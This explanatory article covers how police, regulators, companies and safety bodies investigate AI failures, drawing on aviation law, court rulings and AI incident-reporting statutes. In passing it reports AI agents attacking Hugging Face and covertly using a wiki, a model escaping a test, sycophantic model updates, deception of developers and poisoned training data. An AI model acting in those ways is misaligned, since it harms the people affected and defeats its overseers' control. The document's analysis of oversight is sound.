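# Competing investigations of AI failures by regulators, police and companies

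## Who investigates an AI failure and what each investigator wants

When an AI system injures someone, or damages property or data, several bodies may want to find out why. Police may look for a crime, and the product's regulator may look for a breach of its rules. The company behind the system will usually run its own inquiry. In a few industries, above all aviation, a state body investigates accidents only to prevent future ones. Inquiries that run at the same time into the same event are called parallel investigations. Each investigator has its own purpose and powers, and tends to hold something the others want.

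Ordinary workplace accidents can also lead to several investigations. Burges Salmon's *One Incident = One Investigation?* (2026), a guide from a British law firm, lists seven kinds of inquiry that may follow a single safety incident, including a coroner's inquest, the insurer's enquiries and civil claims for compensation. AI failures differ from these accidents in that much more of the evidence is on the developer's computers rather than at the scene.

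An accident in Tallinn on 26 October 2026 shows the pattern on a small scale. A delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing against a red light, a bus driver braked hard and standing passengers fell. Up to nine people were hurt, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). The robot left before the police arrived, as Loštšin (2026) reported for the Estonian broadcaster ERR in *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*. The municipal bus company said that leaving the scene might be an offence and that police would look into why the robot drove off. The robot's operator, Starship Technologies, said that telemetry, the data a machine sends back to its operator, showed the robot moving to a safe spot beside the road and staying there for several minutes, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies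 delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in an online list of cases. Starship said the robot misread the signal because of night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the signals lined up. Police can check where the robot went against witnesses and street cameras, but they need the company's data to check how its software interpreted the traffic light.

### The four kinds of investigation

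| | Criminal | Regulatory | Internal | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | Police or prosecutors | An authority with power over the product or industry | The company, or a firm it hires | A state body separate from police and regulator |
| Aim | Decide whether someone committed a crime | Find breaches of the rules, then correct or penalise them | Find the fault, fix it, prepare for claims | Find causes and prevent a repeat, without assigning blame or liability |
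| Powers | Arrest, search, seizure | Compel answers; impose fines, recalls or licence conditions; sue | Full access to its own staff and systems, none beyond | Compel evidence where a statute allows; recommend, but not order |
| Standard of proof | Beyond reasonable doubt | Usually "more likely than not" | None | None fixed; investigators state probable causes |
| Usual speed | Months to years | Days for an urgent order, months or years for a penalty | Days or weeks | Months to years |
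| Publishes | Charges, and the evidence used at trial | Orders, penalties, settlements | Whatever the company chooses | A full report with recommendations |

Criminal investigators look for a person or company to prosecute, since an AI system cannot stand trial. For most serious offences, prosecutors must also show what the accused knew, intended or negligently overlooked, so emails and meeting notes are as important to them as any data the system recorded.

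Regulators have a wider choice of outcomes. Burges Salmon explain that a British safety regulator may send a letter notifying a company of a breach, issue a notice with a deadline for fixing it, or prosecute. If it prosecutes, it must meet the criminal standard of proof. A company answering a regulator's first questions therefore may not know which of these it faces.

Internal investigations are the most common kind and usually the fastest. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020), a proposal for investigating accidents with robots that work among people, says they last days or weeks in airlines and hospitals, while national inquiries take months or years. But an in-house team normally examines risks within one organisation and cannot ask whether the regulator or a supplier went wrong. People outside the organisation may not see the results either. EU law requires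 the provider of an AI system to investigate after a serious incident, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, finds no specific requirement that the provider report the results.

Safety investigators want to find out what happened, why, and what should change. Britain has separate branches for air, marine and rail accidents, and none of them takes enforcement action. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can issue subpoenas, and aircraft operators must preserve evidence for it. The country has no equivalent body for AI in general. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, wrote in September 2026 that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts of a major AI incident.

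### Learning and accountability

These inquiries serve two purposes, learning and accountability. For learning, someone has to find the causes of a failure and share them with the people who could repeat it, and those people have to act on them. Accountability means that someone answers for the harm through punishment, a penalty or compensation. Both purposes require the same core facts: the order of events, the software version that was running, the warnings the company had received and how it responded to them.

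After that point the investigators' needs differ, as an invented case from Winfield and colleagues shows. Rose, an elderly woman who lives alone, slips off a chair she has climbed on and lies on the floor until a neighbour finds her. Her assistance robot, which should have called for help, is wandering around the flat. The investigators interview Rose, the neighbour, a paramedic and the cleaner, and they read the robot's data recorder. They conclude that the robot did not cause the fall. It failed to raise the alarm because its wireless link to the flat's sensors kept dropping out, and because regular wiping with disinfectant had almost certainly damaged its own sensors. Among other things, they recommend a backup phone connection and tell the cleaner to stop disinfecting the robot.

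A diagram of causes is enough for preventing another such accident. But a court hearing a claim from Rose would still have to decide whether anyone had failed in a duty to her, and if so, whether it was the retirement complex that ordered the disinfecting or the maker that let every alarm depend on one wireless hub.

The usual reason for separating safety investigations from punishment is to encourage candour. A technician who admits to skipping a test helps prevent the next accident, but may also help convict a colleague or herself. In aviation, Winfield and colleagues write, investigators may use what they collect in a major inquiry only for safety, and airlines keep their safety teams away from discipline so that staff will talk openly. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on AI governance, goes further and argues that operators, regulators and investigators must be separate institutions,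 since otherwise operators tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicise them. The reasoning is plausible, but counts and interviews are needed to establish how often fear of punishment silences people.

Investigators also conflict over timing. Engineers want to fix a dangerous fault the same night, while a prosecutor wants the faulty version left unchanged. Prosecutors may also withhold evidence until trial, even when other companies could use it immediately.

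Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Research cited by Winfield and colleagues uses the term "moral crumple zones" for arrangements in which a human operator takes the blame for errors not entirely within their control. If a remote supervisor goes to prison for harm caused by a badly designed robot, someone has been punished, but the design may not change.

The two aims also support each other. Safety investigators can only make recommendations, and a company that ignores them has more to fear from a regulator or a court. Recommendations also don't give an injured person the answer they are entitled to.

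### How information moves and where it stops

Police can compel access to evidence with a search warrant, and regulators can demand documents and answers. Refusing a regulator's demand can be an offence. An answer that the law obliges a person to give is called a compelled statement, and courts in many countries limit its use against that person.

Authorities also share material under agreements with one another. In Britain, when police suspect that a death at work was a negligent homicide, they lead the investigation and should work with the other authorities under what Burges Salmon call the Work Related Death Protocol.

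Two legal barriers, however, restrict the sharing of evidence. The first is legal privilege, the right to withhold certain communications with lawyers, and work done for litigation, from investigators and courts. A company that expects a lawsuit therefore has a reason to let its lawyers commission the internal investigation, and outsiders may then never read the most complete account of the failure. The second barrier covers protected records, such as cockpit recordings or witness interviews, which a safety investigator may not normally give to others. This protection is limited because the safety report itself is public, and Burges Salmon warn that other investigations may refer to its conclusions.

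Much of what outsiders know about failures at AI companies has come from voluntary disclosure. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public learned of that summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. State bodies may also depend on companies' cooperation. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models by agreement with their developers, who could withdraw at any time as of early 2026, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026).

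An investigator invited by a company works on the company's terms. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers work on its premises for six days in all. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but OpenAI set the dates in scope and could strike non-public information from the published text. METR was also aware that its report might deter developers from inviting outsiders again, which an investigator with subpoena power has less reason to worry about. METR says this concern affected judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

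### Why the developer holds most of the evidence

After a car crash, police can impound the wreck, and experts for each side can examine the brakes a year later in the same condition. Investigators can find dents and perhaps some stored data in a robot's body, but they usually have to look elsewhere to explain its behaviour.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what investigators need when a failure involves an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by acting on its surroundings or on other software. They need activity logs, including the transcript, which records the agent's actions during one run and, if the company kept it, its written reasoning. They also need the system's documentation, access to the system, and information about the tools it used. Public databases of AI incidents seldom hold this material because it is sensitive and reporting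 is voluntary.

How much an investigator can conclude depends on what evidence they can access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant, built on another company's model, starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The financial firm has the logs, the instructions given to the assistant and the documents it consulted, so it can look for a planted instruction or a corrupted document. Only the model's developer has the training data and the weights (the numbers fixed in training that determine what the model does), so only the developer can test whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. A regulator who arrives afterwards sees the inputs and outputs, and needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model to see anything more. Dehghantanha and Homayoun found no standard procedure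 for obtaining that cooperation.

Being able to rerun the model matters as much as any document. AI systems often choose among possible outputs partly at random, so a single run proves little. Investigators need to recreate the situation many times with the same test settings, changing one element at a time. Providers can update a model without notice, so a regulator who queries the service a month later may be testing a different model. Some evidence disappears sooner. A running model's working memory rarely outlasts the task, and recorders overwrite old data after 17 to 25 hours in a typical aircraft and after as little as 30 seconds in some cars.

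*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, argues that a bad action alone cannot show that a model meant harm, and that closer study of worrying behaviour has mostly found benign explanations. METR considers extensive access necessary for a thorough inquiry, including running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar incidents, The Decoder reported.

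Investigators can use a warrant to seize a copy of a model's weights from a server, but the weights are of little use without the surrounding software, suitable computers and people who know how to run the system, and the company usually has all of these. Having the evidence also does not guarantee an answer. Ezell and colleagues note that when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering in April 2025, the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which could only suggest that several changes had combined badly.

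### One accident, four inquiries

Suppose a delivery robot fails to stop at dusk and breaks a pedestrian's leg. A courier firm operates the robot, and a separate developer trained the model that steers it. This example is invented, but similar injuries have led to lawsuits. Cortright (2026) reported in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* on a woman who says a delivery robot struck her repeatedly.

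The police photograph the pavement, interview bystanders and take away the robot, whose storage holds a few minutes of video. They want to know whether the remote supervisor was watching and whether a manager had dismissed earlier near misses, so they send both companies a preservation letter, a formal demand to keep records that may become evidence. If the pedestrian dies, the case may become a homicide inquiry.

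The regulator that licenses the robots demands the logs, the test results and a list of previous collisions. It can suspend the fleet within days if the early answers alarm it. It only needs to identify a breach of the licence, not a guilty individual, and it may impose a fine a year later.

The developer's engineers have the robot's logs within the hour. They rerun the scene and find that, in low light, the model mistakes a person under an umbrella for a signpost. By the weekend they have corrected the model on every robot in the fleet. The fix makes the streets safer, but it also overwrites the version the police wanted to test, which is lost unless somebody kept a copy. The company's report on the inquiry may be privileged because its lawyers ordered the inquiry.

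A safety investigator would interview the supervisor in confidence, ask why the developer had tested so little at dusk, and find out whether other makers' robots had the same weakness. In Britain this robot would fall outside the remit of the air, marine and rail accident investigation branches, so the inquiry might never happen. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) rehearsed an inquiry of this kind in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*. They staged an accident with a volunteer in a powered suit, then had other volunteers question the wearer and the witnesses and consider their accounts alongside the data the machine had recorded.

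## What the law lets investigators share and keep back

Aviation has detailed law for crashes that both safety investigators and police want to examine. Much of it rests on the Convention on International Civil Aviation, signed in Chicago in 1944, whose Annex 13 covers accident investigation. AI has no counterpart, and the newer AI statutes mostly require companies to report incidents. Who gets the evidence after most AI failures therefore depends on general rules about compelled answers, sharing between authorities and legal privilege.

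### Annex 13 and the balancing test

The UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) maintains Annex 13, which makes preventing accidents and incidents the sole objective of a safety investigation, as Desjardin explained in *ICAO provisions on the protection of accident/incident investigation records* (2020). Each state must have an investigation authority that is independent of its aviation regulators. The authority must also work separately from any judicial or administrative proceedings, according to AIN's trade press article *Aviation Heeds Lessons from ICAO Annex 13* (2023). Police may still open their own inquiry into the same crash.

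Paragraph 5.12 of the annex covers protected records. The English High Court set out the paragraph's 2020 wording in *HM Senior Coroner for West Sussex v Chief Constable of Sussex Police* (2022). The paragraph protects cockpit sound and video recordings whoever holds them, but protects other records only while the investigation authority holds them. Those other records include witness statements, messages between the people operating the aircraft, medical information, air traffic control recordings, the investigators' own analysis and the draft report.

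A state may release these records for another purpose, such as a prosecution, only if an authority it has chosen finds that disclosure "outweighs the likely adverse domestic and international impact" on the current investigation or any future one. The authority must therefore consider how pilots and foreign governments might act after a future crash. A separate paragraph prohibits making cockpit footage public, even if an application for its release succeeds.

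The protection covers what investigators collect but not the underlying facts. If a pilot tells safety investigators that she skipped a checklist, police must pass the balancing test to get the interview notes, but they can also question her themselves, and she may decline to answer. Under Annex 13, states are to send anyone requesting a record to its original source where possible. Investigators may include protected material in their final report only where it is pertinent to their analysis, and any material they include loses its protection.

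### How European law divides the evidence

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) applies the same principles in its member states and adds practical rules for two teams working at the same crash site. Under Article 5(6), safety investigations must be independent of any proceedings to apportion blame. Article 11 gives the lead safety investigator immediate access to the site, wreckage and flight recorders, and the power to question witnesses, even if a judicial inquiry is under way.

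Article 12 covers cases where a prosecutor or judge opens an inquiry alongside the safety investigation. The safety investigator keeps custody of the recorders and physical evidence, and the judicial authority may send an official to accompany them. The safety investigator needs that authority's agreement before any test that might alter or destroy evidence, but may go ahead if it has not agreed within two weeks. Even where the judicial authority has the power to seize evidence, the safety investigator must have immediate and unlimited access to it. The two-week limit is for objects like a cracked bolt, which a laboratory may have to cut in half. Software is easier because each team can test its own copy, provided somebody saved the right version.

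If safety investigators suspect sabotage or another unlawful act against the aircraft, they must tell the competent authorities immediately but may continue their own work. Before any accident happens, member states must also have arrangements for how the authorities will manage access to the site, preserve evidence, exchange information and settle conflicts with each other.

In Europe, Article 14 reserves witness statements, witnesses' identities, investigators' notes and cockpit recordings for safety investigations only. Crew communications may also be used in other efforts to improve aviation safety. A court or other competent authority can override both restrictions by applying the same balancing test as in Annex 13, but it may release only the data "strictly necessary" for the purpose. England has since given comparable protection to safety interviews in health care.

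Safety information can still reach the people who can prevent another crash, because Article 15 requires the investigation authority to pass relevant information to the manufacturers, maintenance firms, operators and trainers concerned. A company that investigates its own AI system has no general duty to share what it finds with its competitors.

### When the American safety board gives up the lead

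In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has priority over other federal agencies in investigating most transport accidents. *Title 49—Transportation § 1131* of the U.S. Code requires it to let those agencies take part, but they may not help decide the probable cause. If the Attorney General, after consulting the board's chairman, notifies the board that an intentional criminal act may have caused the accident, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) takes over the lead, though the board may continue investigating.

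The word "intentional" excludes many crimes. If prosecutors suspect that a manager recklessly ignored warnings about a faulty autopilot, the section gives them no right to take over the investigation. They can still run a parallel inquiry and approach witnesses directly. The board and the other agencies must exchange "appropriate information" in good time, though the section does not define "appropriate".

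The board also has priority only over other federal agencies. In 2024 Congress changed the wording for highway accidents, so that the board now investigates the crashes it selects "concurrent with any State investigation". The board and the state must coordinate so that each has timely access to the information it needs, including for the state's criminal inquiries. The change matters for automated cars because state and local police are usually the first to arrive at a road crash.

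Giving prosecutors the lead can threaten the safety inquiry. ATC News' *ICAO strengthens global framework for accident investigations, addresses conflicts of interest* reported that ICAO decided to update Annex 13 after several accidents in which authorities suspected unlawful interference. Those cases had raised doubts about whether safety investigators could work independently or finish their inquiries.

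A second American rule limits how people who sue can use the board's work. Under *Title 49—Transportation § 1154* of the U.S. Code, no part of a board report on an accident may be used as evidence in a civil suit for damages from that accident. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 835.2 Definitions* (2011) defines that report as the one containing the board's determinations, including the probable cause. The definition excludes investigators' factual reports, which lawyers do use. A family suing over a plane crash can therefore show a jury the measurements from the wreckage, but it must hire its own expert to explain why the aircraft crashed.

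Section 1154 also restricts access to cockpit and surface vehicle recordings. Before granting access, a judge must review the recording in private and find that a party cannot have a fair trial without it. The judge must then limit its use to that case.

English law treats reports in nearly the opposite way. Civil courts admit reports by the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), the British government's air safety investigators, and many claims are settled on the basis of them. But the reports are inadmissible in criminal trials, as the High Court noted in 2022, so the police have to establish the cause of an accident themselves.

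### The Shoreham and Norfolk rulings

On 22 August 2015, a Hawker Hunter jet crashed onto a main road during an air show at Shoreham in southern England, killing eleven people. The pilot, Andrew Hill, survived. Both the police and the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) investigated. The police then asked the High Court for some of the AAIB's material in *Sussex Police v Secretary of State for Transport & Anor* (2016), apparently the first application of its kind in England and Wales.

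The judges refused to release what Hill had told the AAIB. Mr Justice Singh thought it "almost inconceivable" that a court could properly order the release of such statements. He reasoned that it would make witnesses in later accidents less candid. It would also be unfair to Hill, because the AAIB can compel answers and it was unclear whether it routinely cautions people first, as police do. The police could interview Hill themselves and, as the judge understood it, had already done so.

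The court did release film from cameras in the cockpit. The film was a direct record of the flight, with significant potential value to the police. Singh did not believe that its release would deter other pilots from filming, because the law had not required the cameras and Hill had fitted them for leisure and private commercial reasons.

The police also wanted reports on test flights by a specialist pilot and engineering reports on the aircraft's condition. The court refused both and gave its reasons in a confidential annex. During the case the police dropped requests for the AAIB's speed calculations and a laboratory report. Singh agreed with that decision and saw no reason why the police could not investigate those matters themselves.

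The police could show the film only to their experts, prosecutors and any defendants with their lawyers, and had to return it when the criminal proceedings ended.

The Norfolk case, which the same judges heard at the same time, concerned a helicopter crash that killed four men in March 2014. The coroner, who had to establish how they died, ordered the AAIB to hand over the cockpit voice and flight data recording or a transcript. She twice fined its chief inspector £100 for not complying, according to the UK Inquest Law Blog's *There is no public interest in having unnecessary duplication of Investigations*. The court held that a coroner's general power to demand documents did not override the special law on air accidents. Only the High Court could order disclosure, so the judges quashed the notices and the fines, as the New Law Journal's *Coroner* (2016) reported.

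The Lord Chief Justice also said that, to avoid duplication, a coroner should accept the AAIB's findings on the cause unless there is credible evidence that its investigation was "incomplete, flawed or deficient". According to the UK Inquest Law Blog, this will probably apply to other expert investigators if they are independent, which would exclude a hospital's report on its own mistake. By the same reasoning, a coroner would not have to accept an AI developer's findings on the cause of a failure in its own model.

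In 2022 the High Court refused the Shoreham coroner's application for the film and related expert reports because she had not met this test. A friend of Hill's, a children's cancer doctor, had written a paper suggesting that reduced blood flow to the brain had impaired Hill's thinking. The doctor was neither independent nor an expert in aviation medicine, and the AAIB had already examined whether Hill was impaired. The coroner accepted that she had no credible evidence of a gap in the AAIB's work, and the judges held that a credible suggestion of a gap was not enough.

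The two Shoreham judgments are not fully consistent. In 2016 Singh relied on Hill's choice to film. In 2022 the judges held that the law protects all cockpit images equally, and that releasing them could discourage pilots from fitting cameras whether or not the law requires them. The purpose of each request explains some of the difference, since police must prove a crime for themselves while a coroner largely repeats the safety investigators' work.

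The evidence that disclosure deters cooperation was also modest. In 2016 Singh treated the effect on witnesses as obvious. In 2022 Julian Firth, an AAIB principal inspector, told the court that several experts had said they would not help him again after an inquest made their role known. He also knew of flight crews who had changed how they handled recordings because of disclosures elsewhere. His testimony was first-hand, but it came from an organisation defending its own records, and it did not show how often such effects occur. In 2010 an Ontario appeal court upheld the release of a cockpit recording in a damages case, noting that nobody had given the trial judge evidence of a chilling effect.

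### Compelled statements

A criminal suspect may refuse to answer police questions, but often has to answer questions from a regulator or a safety investigator. If prosecutors could obtain those answers afterwards, the right to silence would offer little protection.

In the 1980s, government inspectors questioned Ernest Saunders, the former chief executive of the brewer Guinness, about a corporate fraud under a law that penalised refusal to answer. Prosecutors later read his answers to a jury over three days. The jury convicted him on twelve counts and he received a five-year sentence, according to the Human Rights Guide. The European Court of Human Rights found in *Saunders v. the United Kingdom* (1996) that he had not had a fair trial.

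The judges objected to the use of Saunders's answers at trial, not to the inspectors' questions. According to the European Court of Human Rights' summary of the judgment, the right to a fair trial did not apply to the proceedings before the inspectors. The British government argued that Saunders's answers were not directly incriminating, but the judges held that the protection covered neutral remarks too, since a prosecutor can use them to undermine a defendant's story. *Ban Self Incrimination After Saunders Judgment* points out that the protection does not cover voluntary statements. This distinction is awkward for someone who talks willingly to a safety investigator, knowing that the investigator could compel an answer.

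The judges also excluded material that exists independently of a suspect's will, such as blood samples or documents seized under a warrant. An AI system's logs and transcripts would presumably fall into that group, but an engineer's explanation of why she approved the system would not.

Whether prosecutors may use leads from a compelled answer is a harder question, and it depends on the type of immunity. Suppose a delivery robot hits someone and its remote supervisor must tell a regulator what she was doing at the time. She admits that she was watching a film and adds that she had joked about it in a message to a colleague. Use immunity bars only the use of the statement itself, so the jury would not hear her admission, but police could still look for the message and use it. Derivative use immunity is broader and keeps out the message too, unless prosecutors can show that they found it without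 her help.

American law protects both compelled testimony and the evidence derived from it. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the government may override a witness's constitutional right against self-incrimination only if it gives up the use of both. Prosecutors must then prove that their evidence came from an independent source. English law often protects only the testimony. After Saunders's case, Parliament barred prosecutors in most criminal trials from using answers given to company inspectors, but it did not similarly bar evidence found through those answers.

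The broader rule can defeat a prosecution. In 1987 Congress gave Oliver North, a former White House aide, immunity and had him testify on television about secret arms sales to Iran. Prosecutors sealed evidence they had gathered before he testified and later won convictions. An appeals court set these aside in 1990 because trial witnesses might have drawn on what they had heard North say. Prosecutors dropped the case the next year. An investigator who compels testimony early may learn the cause sooner, but somebody has to keep that testimony away from the prosecution team and its witnesses.

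Unlike its employees, an American corporation has no right against self-incrimination, so it cannot refuse to hand over its records on the ground that they prove its guilt.

### Passing evidence between civil and criminal authorities

US authorities may run civil and criminal inquiries side by side and share much of what they find. The leading case is *United States v. Kordel* (1970). While the Food and Drug Administration considered prosecuting a company over misbranded health products, the government sent the company written questions in a civil case, and a vice-president answered them. Prosecutors later won convictions against him and the company's president, and both argued that the government had unfairly used the civil case to build the criminal one.

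The Supreme Court disagreed. The vice-president could have refused to answer by invoking his right against self-incrimination, and he had not done so. But the justices said the result might be different if the government brought a civil action solely to get evidence for a prosecution, or if it failed to tell the defendant in a civil case that it was considering criminal charges.

*United States v. Stringer* (2008) tested how open the government must be. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, was investigating suspected accounting fraud at a maker of infrared cameras. Federal prosecutors were also interested but had no visible role while the SEC took testimony. SEC staff gave witnesses a standard form warning them that they could decline to incriminate themselves and that prosecutors might receive their answers. When a defence lawyer asked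 about the prosecutors' involvement, the SEC's lawyer would not discuss it.

A trial judge threw out the charges because of this secrecy, but a federal appeals court reinstated them. In the appeals court's view, officials may not lie about a criminal inquiry, but they need not announce one if they have given a clear warning. An AI company's answer to a regulator may therefore reach a prosecutor the company has not been told about.

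Prosecutors can share evidence with regulators less easily than regulators can share it with them. Federal prosecutors often gather evidence through a grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring charges. Secrecy rules generally prevent prosecutors from giving grand jury material to a civil regulator without a court order. A regulator who needs to order a recall may therefore not know what prosecutors have learned about the defect.

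### Privilege for a company's own inquiry

Many internal investigations in the United States follow the pattern of *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Accountants found that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug company, had made questionable payments to foreign officials. The company's chief lawyer sent managers a questionnaire and interviewed staff. The tax authorities then demanded the answers and the interview notes.

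The Supreme Court held that legal privilege covered what employees told the company's lawyers when their superiors had directed them to speak so that the company could get legal advice. A lower court had limited the privilege to senior managers who could act on that advice. The justices rejected this limit because junior and middle-ranking employees often have the information a lawyer needs. They also gave strong protection to lawyers' notes of the interviews, which may reveal the lawyers' thinking about the case.

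The privilege protects communications, not the underlying facts. The tax authorities could question the same employees, who could not refuse to describe a payment merely because they had already told a lawyer about it. A developer cannot make its ordinary logs privileged by sending them to its lawyers. But a memo its engineers write for those lawyers to explain why the model failed may well be privileged, and that memo could be the most useful document for other developers. Privilege depends heavily on the purpose of the work, and American courts have refused it to several reports on data breaches.

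The company owns this privilege, so it can hand an engineer's interview to prosecutors in the hope of lenient treatment, even if the engineer objects. Company lawyers therefore begin such interviews with an "Upjohn warning". A witness who gives a statement to air accident investigators has more protection, because a court must weigh the effect of disclosure on future investigations before police can see the statement.

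### What the texts leave out

Statutes and judgments are a poor guide to how often investigators follow the rules. Judgments cover only disputes that go to court, and informal agreements, quiet refusals and leaks rarely do. In the 2016 Shoreham case, the lawyers found one earlier British ruling on the regulations and three foreign cases on releasing air accident material.

The Shoreham film shows that even a precise order may not be followed. Before Hill's trial in 2019, neither the police nor the prosecutors applied for permission to use the film in court. They realised this only after the trial had begun, and the judge had to make a series of urgent rulings so that the jury could see the film. After the jury acquitted Hill, the police returned the film to the AAIB but kept copies. The chief constable later admitted that this was a serious breach of the 2016 order.

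The same uncertainty applies to the European rules. Member states must send the European Commission their advance arrangements between safety investigators and judicial authorities, but a signed arrangement does not show whether prosecutors answer within two weeks when investigators ask to cut open a damaged part.

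## AI incident reporting laws and their gaps

The rules on sharing evidence only help once an authority knows that something has gone wrong. Unlike a plane crash, a model's escape from a test may be known only to its developer. Reporting laws are meant to deal with this problem. By December 2026 the European Union and California had such laws for advanced AI models, and New York's was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

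| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| To whom | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, any suitable authority |
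| How fast | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; lasting disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | The same | Death or injury from loss of control or from misuse of a model's weights; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer by a model |
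| Who else may see it | No right of access for the public | The Commission and, in some cases, fundamental rights bodies | Legislature, governor, state agencies and federal government, but not the public |
| Can the recipient investigate? | Yes, and it can impose fines | Yes, and it must act within seven days | It reviews reports, but the reporting section gives it no power to compel evidence |
| Applies | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | In practice, probably from December 2027 | Since January 2026 |

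### General-purpose models in Europe

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the systems built on them. Article 55 covers the most powerful models. It normally applies to companies that used at least 10²⁵ operations to train a model deployed in the EU, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a METR guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026). These companies must track, document and report serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures.

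Article 55 sets no deadline in days. The deadlines come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission accepts as a way to show compliance. Companies that sign the Code have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) wrongly attributes the two-day and 15-day limits to Article 55. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta has not, so it must show compliance another way.

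The Code calls for much of the information an outside investigator would want. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, the first report must describe the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the available evidence. The company then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. By then it must have analysed the root cause, including the inputs, the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed. It must keep the records for at least five years.

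The Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm act legal doubts this will hold in practice. Its doubt seems reasonable because the AI Office both receives the reports and enforces the law. Unlike a pilot talking to safety investigators, an AI company that reports to the AI Office explains its mistake to a body that may fine it.

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reported that fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a company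 for giving it incomplete information.

### High-risk systems and the duty not to alter them

Article 73 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education or critical infrastructure. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report as soon as it has established a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the business using the system, becomes aware of the incident. A provider that does not yet know enough may send an incomplete report first.

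The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that might affect a later evaluation of the causes. The same paragraph lists corrective action as part of the investigation, so an emergency patch probably counts as an alteration.

This duty is weaker than the European rule on destructive tests after air accidents, because an AI provider only has to give notice. In the invented delivery robot case, the developer could email the regulator on Friday evening and overwrite the faulty model on every robot on Saturday. Article 73 does not expressly require the developer to keep a copy of the old version. Article 55 has no similar rule about altering a model.

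Some industries have their own reporting systems. For medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, so a death caused by an AI diagnostic tool would be reported under the medical device rules instead.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the article's start date as 2 August 2026. But the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Since Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, it probably has little practical effect before December 2027. The Omnibus did not delay Article 55, whose duties apply from 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI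 obligations under the AI Act*.

### California and New York

California's law requires much less detail than the EU Code. *California Senate Bill 53* (AGORA, 2025) says a report must contain the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The report does not have to explain the cause. Members of the public can also file reports. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's is optional.

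Unlike the 15-day rule, the 24-hour rule requires a company that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury to tell whichever authority is appropriate, which may be the police. A criminal investigator may therefore be the first official to hear of the most urgent cases.

The penalties also leave a gap. All developers above the computing threshold must report, but the penalty clause that Kodama and Chen quote covers only "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, who face up to $1 million per violation.

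Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Attorney General or the emergency office may send them to the legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government, after weighing risks to trade secrets and security. The reporting section does not restrict how recipients use the reports, so it does not prevent a report from reaching a prosecutor. From 1 January 2027, the emergency office must publish a yearly summary with anonymised and combined information. Other developers may learn from it that a certain kind of failure happened, but they will probably not learn enough to check their own models for the same fault.

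New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under California's law. Kodama and Chen describe the two laws as otherwise quite similar, though New York's has more detailed requirements for companies' safety frameworks. The shorter deadline helps only if the event counts as reportable.

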